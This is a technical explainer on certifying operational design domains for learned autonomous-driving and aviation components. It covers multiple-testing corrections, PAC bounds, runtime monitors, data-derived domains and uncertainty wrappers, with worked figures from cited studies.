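If all 20 conditions have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, none is acceptable, but each still has a 5% chance of passing. The expected number of false passes is one, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Every condition in an ODD built from those passes would be unacceptable. This is the worst case for false passes. If the true rate were 2% everywhere, the expected number would be only 0.05.

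One repair, called a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of conditions. Each condition must then pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 runs without a failure instead of 299. The chance of any false pass among the 20 conditions is then at most 5%.

The other fix is to choose the conditions with one set of runs and certify them with another. If the developer runs each condition 100 times, picks the three that look best, and tests those again with new runs, only those three conditions need the correction.

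| Procedure | Runs per condition | Total runs | Chance of any false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate tests at 95% | 299 | 5,980 | up to 64% |
| Correction for 20 tests | 597 | 11,940 | at most 5% |
| Choose three, then retest them | 100, then 408 new ones | 3,224 | at most 5% |

Retesting needs the fewest runs, but the developer gives up 17 conditions after only 100 runs each. The new runs also can't be used to adjust the conditions they test. If the developer looks at a failure in the second set, narrows the condition to exclude it and counts the remaining runs as a pass, the error returns.

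### Learn then Test for a list of conditions

The *Learn then Test* procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues, which served above to set a confidence threshold, is the general form of this correction. It works for any list of candidates fixed before the calibration data arrive, whether they are thresholds, weather conditions or whole monitors:

1. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that it is unacceptable, for example that its failure rate is at least 1%.
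2. Compute a p-value, the largest probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis is true. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs it is the binomial probability of $k$ or fewer failures at a rate of 1%.
3. Reject hypotheses by a rule that keeps the probability of even one wrong rejection below $\delta$.
4. Use any of the candidates whose hypotheses fell.

The Bonferroni rule in step 3 requires a p-value of at most $\delta$ divided by the number of candidates. A condition with one failure can still pass, but needs 818 runs instead of 597. The procedure can also enforce two requirements at once, such as a limit on failures and one on false alarms, by using the larger of the two p-values. With 95% confidence, all the certified candidates are simultaneously valid, so the developer can choose freely among them, for instance to maximize driving time.

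Testing in a fixed order, the alternative to dividing $\delta$, works badly for a list of conditions because it stops at the first condition that fails its test. Suppose all 20 conditions are good, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so testing in order certifies about three conditions on average before it stops. With 597 runs per condition, the Bonferroni rule certifies about eleven on average. A fixed order suits thresholds better, because a stricter threshold is usually safer than a more lenient one, whereas conditions such as fog and darkness have no natural order.

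### The guarantee for a learned rule

If a system fails in 5% of runs regardless of the conditions, a group of 30 runs has a 21% chance of containing no failures. Among 20 such groups, about four would have no failures, and a decision tree could mark them as safe although they are no better than the rest. Fitting a tree means choosing among far more than 20 regions, so it can find more groups that look safe by chance.

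Torfah and colleagues describe the usual guarantee for a learned monitor as a PAC guarantee, which here limits how often the monitor is wrong. The textbook version for a finite list of candidate rules is another Bonferroni correction. If a rule chosen from $N$ candidates classifies all $m$ independent examples correctly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

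For a million candidate rules, 500 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.4%. The bound depends heavily on how simple the rules are. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division of TaxiNet's inputs into 16 times of day, six cloud types, four rain levels, eight starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. If a rule can label each combination freely, there are $2^{6144}$ candidates, and a bound of 5% would take about 85,000 examples. Small trees therefore take fewer examples to certify, and they are also easier to read.

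The error rate in the formula combines false alarms and missed dangers, so if 4% of situations are dangerous, a monitor with an error rate of 3.4% could miss more than four in five of them. The bound also requires independent examples, but successive moments of one run are not independent. It applies to the distribution the developer wrote into the simulator, where it rains in a third of runs, not to the weather at a particular airport.

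### Refining the rule with its own errors

A later version of the method adds a loop. The developer runs the simulator with the current monitor, collects the situations in which it was wrong, adds them to the training data and fits a new monitor. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis that applies a variant of this loop to driving, restates its definition of an ODD. If $\sigma$ is a sequence of observations, $\varphi$ the set of runs that meet the safety requirement and $d$ the number of steps to look ahead, the domain is

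$$D = \{\sigma : \tau\tau' \in \varphi \text{ for every run } \tau \text{ that looks like } \sigma \text{ and every continuation } \tau' \text{ of } d \text{ steps}\}$$

If a failure is possible in one situation, the domain therefore excludes every situation that produces the same sensor readings. If the aircraft cannot detect skid marks, and any stretch of runway might have them, the domain is empty. A learned rule is less strict because it is based on how often failures follow an observation.

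Cluitmans simulated a car that has to avoid a parked car and brakes when the monitor raises an alarm. In the simplest of three scenarios, the trees kept collisions very rare with a stable number of alarms. In the two more complex scenarios, they overfitted the training runs and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent.

The loop can also create the same problem as the 20 conditions. A developer who tests each new monitor at 95% confidence and stops at the first pass has up to twenty chances of a lucky pass in twenty rounds. A safe procedure uses new runs in every round and allows round $i$ a failure probability of $5\%/(i(i+1))$, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To certify an error rate of at most 1% when no errors are observed, the first round then needs 368 runs and the twentieth needs 900.

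*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with a probabilistic model of how the system moves from one state to the next. Each transition probability is an interval instead of a single number, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any values within the intervals allow. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same sensors would. Skurka and colleagues also prove that the model converges to an optimal one as refinement continues, but this does not establish how far off the model is after a given number of runs. The method also assumes that engineers already know which states and transitions exist.

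### A monitor for fifteen driving controllers

In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) report error rates for driving, though only in the CARLA simulator. Their car has 15 steering networks, each trained in different conditions. A monitor uses the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to the car ahead to estimate each network's probability of breaking a safety rule, then picks the network with the lowest probability. If that probability is still too high, the car abstains and a slow, safe controller takes over.

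Each of the 1,000 learning rounds tests the network and conditions about which the estimate is most uncertain. The lane-keeping task has 140 combinations of conditions, so with 15 networks there are 2,100 cases, more than twice the number of rounds. The method estimates the untested cases with a logistic model, which assumes that each condition shifts the log-odds of a violation by a fixed amount.

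Under this assumption, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues bound the "regret", which is how much more likely a violation is, in the worst conditions, with the chosen network than with the best one. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. It does not limit how often violations occur. If the best of the 15 networks leaves its lane in 40% of runs in heavy rain, a car whose monitor has zero regret does too, unless the monitor abstains.

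In conditions that at least one of the 15 networks had been trained for, averaging their outputs broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and in almost 90% of runs with pedestrians and other traffic. The monitor, which could choose one of the networks or abstain, did better. But even when Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tolerated a false alarm rate of 30%, at least 20% of runs in the first task and 30% in the second still ended in a violation. A boundary learned this way can improve a weak system, but these violation rates are far too high for an ODD.

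### A region drawn around recorded data

Simulated failures are not always available. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead build the domain from records of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Each record $x_i$, such as a combination of altitude and speed, gets an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$ that is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities combine as

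$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A point with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two nearby records has a combined affinity of 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The point is inside the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. If the developer has records of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the method reduces the contributions of the records nearest to those conditions until the combined affinity there is low enough to exclude them.

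Split conformal prediction on held-out records sets the threshold for inclusion in the domain. If the allowed exclusion rate is 10%, a new record from the same source falls outside the domain at most 10% of the time. This guarantee keeps the system available by limiting wrongful exclusions, but it does not limit how often the system fails inside the domain. Christensen and colleagues state that unsafe conditions remain inside the domain if they occur in the records, and that robustness to distribution shift is untested.

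Tests of the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known domains used 622,110 records for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true domain. However, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. These figures don't contradict the 10% budget, because the test points covered large parts of the domain that the records did not.

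The shape of the region also matters. When the developers cut a hole in the vertical domain, the smallest convex region around the remaining records wrongly accepted 55% of the points in the hole. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it also had records from the hole. A list of ranges, with a minimum and a maximum for each quantity, would also wrongly accept a dangerous combination in the middle, such as moderate speed on a road that is just freezing.

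### An error bound for each leaf of a tree

Uncertainty wrappers, developed by Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, again use a readable tree, but they choose its regions and certify them on separate data. A wrapper surrounds an existing model, such as a traffic-sign classifier, without changing it. The developer grows a decision tree on one part of the data, splitting situations by factors such as rain, darkness and blur. The developer then uses another part to count the model's errors in each leaf and compute the exact binomial bound on the error rate. The wrapper looks up the leaf that matches the current situation on the road and returns its bound. A separate check estimates whether the vehicle is still in the kind of place the model was built for.

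Each bound is valid for its own leaf, as with calibration in fixed groups. But if the vehicle drives only in the leaves with the lowest bounds, the developer has again picked winners, and the bounds need a correction for the number of leaves. For a tree with eight leaves and 95% confidence:

| Calibration images in a leaf, all correct | Bound for this leaf alone | Bound valid for all eight leaves |
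|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.10% |

The correction loosens the bound by less than a factor of two. Having few calibration drives in a leaf loosens it far more, so a tree with many fine distinctions is of little use unless the rare leaves get extra drives.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses rules with soft boundaries instead of a tree. Each rule describes a cloud of similar conditions by a typical example, such as clear weather on a city street in daytime with an image contrast of 0.67. For a cloud with $n$ examples and an observed error rate $\gamma$, the method adds a multiple of $\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}$ to allow for sampling error.

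This margin fails for clouds with no errors, where a developer would most like to use it. In those clouds $\gamma$ is zero, so the margin is also zero, whether $n$ is 10 or 10,000. With 10 examples and no errors, the exact upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 26%. The clouds also form around the same examples used to calculate the error rate, so the figures need fresh data even where the margin is sensible.

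### Safety regions for a platoon of vehicles

Carlevaro and colleagues tested "probabilistic safety regions" on simulated platooning, in which vehicles follow one another closely and exchange braking messages by radio. A classifier scores how safe each configuration looks from quantities such as speed, spacing and the rate of lost messages. The developer then shifts a single boundary until the region meets a stated limit, so that few or none of the configurations that led to a collision in the calibration data remain inside.

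Because the candidate regions are nested, the search for the boundary needs no correction for trying many candidates. If the developer has 299 independent collision examples and sets the boundary just on the safe side of the safest-looking one, then at most 1% of colliding configurations fall inside the region, with 95% confidence. If the developer tries 20 classifiers and keeps the one with the largest region, the same guarantee requires 597 collision examples.

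This limit, like that of the driver warning system calibrated on dangerous situations, bounds the share of dangerous cases that fall inside the region. The share of the region that is dangerous can be much higher. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 configurations lead to a collision and 1% of those, or 50, lie inside the region. If the region also holds 2,000 safe configurations, 2.4% of its configurations are dangerous. If it holds only 100 safe ones, a third are dangerous. A developer who wants to write "fewer than 1% of drives fail in these conditions" into an ODD has to bound the failure rate inside the region directly, as an uncertainty wrapper does.

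### Measured reliability and known causes

Engineers can set the boundary from measured reliability, or they can set it from what they know about causes and use statistics only to check it. Aviation practice is closer to the second approach. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) treats an ODD like a requirement. Engineers assign a portion of the operating conditions to each subsystem and refine it to account for safety, the system's architecture and physics.

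The TaxiNet monitor is a good argument for setting the boundary from test results. It flagged clear afternoons, which few experts would have listed as hazards. Learned components fail for reasons that lie in their training data, and knowledge of roads, weather and sensors is little help in identifying those reasons.

The same case also shows why it helps to state a boundary in terms of causes. "Clear afternoons" is a proxy for the shadow, which might be in view in the morning on a runway that points another way. A boundary based on sun angle and heading could carry over to that runway, while one based on hours could exclude the wrong half of the day. The rule was also short-lived, because retraining the network on such images removed the problem in earlier work. A search can only find boundaries in recorded quantities, so people had to look at the failures near the 1,000-foot markers and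 add skid marks to the inputs.

If a developer names a condition in advance, certifying a 1% limit on its failure rate takes 299 runs without a failure. If the developer instead finds a region by searching a million candidates, certifying the same limit takes 1,673 such runs when the search data are reused, but only 299 new ones when the developer fixes the region and tests it afresh. Searching is therefore practical, provided that the developer plans for the second test.

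Knowing why the system fails matters more when the vehicle goes somewhere new, because a certificate covers only the population from which the test runs were drawn. Christensen and colleagues likewise present their method as a supplement to expert knowledge. A sensible order is to use the search to find a candidate region, find out why the system fails outside it, redraw the boundary based on that cause, and only then use the fresh runs to certify the region. If no one can find a cause, the region may still be usable where it was tested, but there is little reason to expect it to hold in another city.
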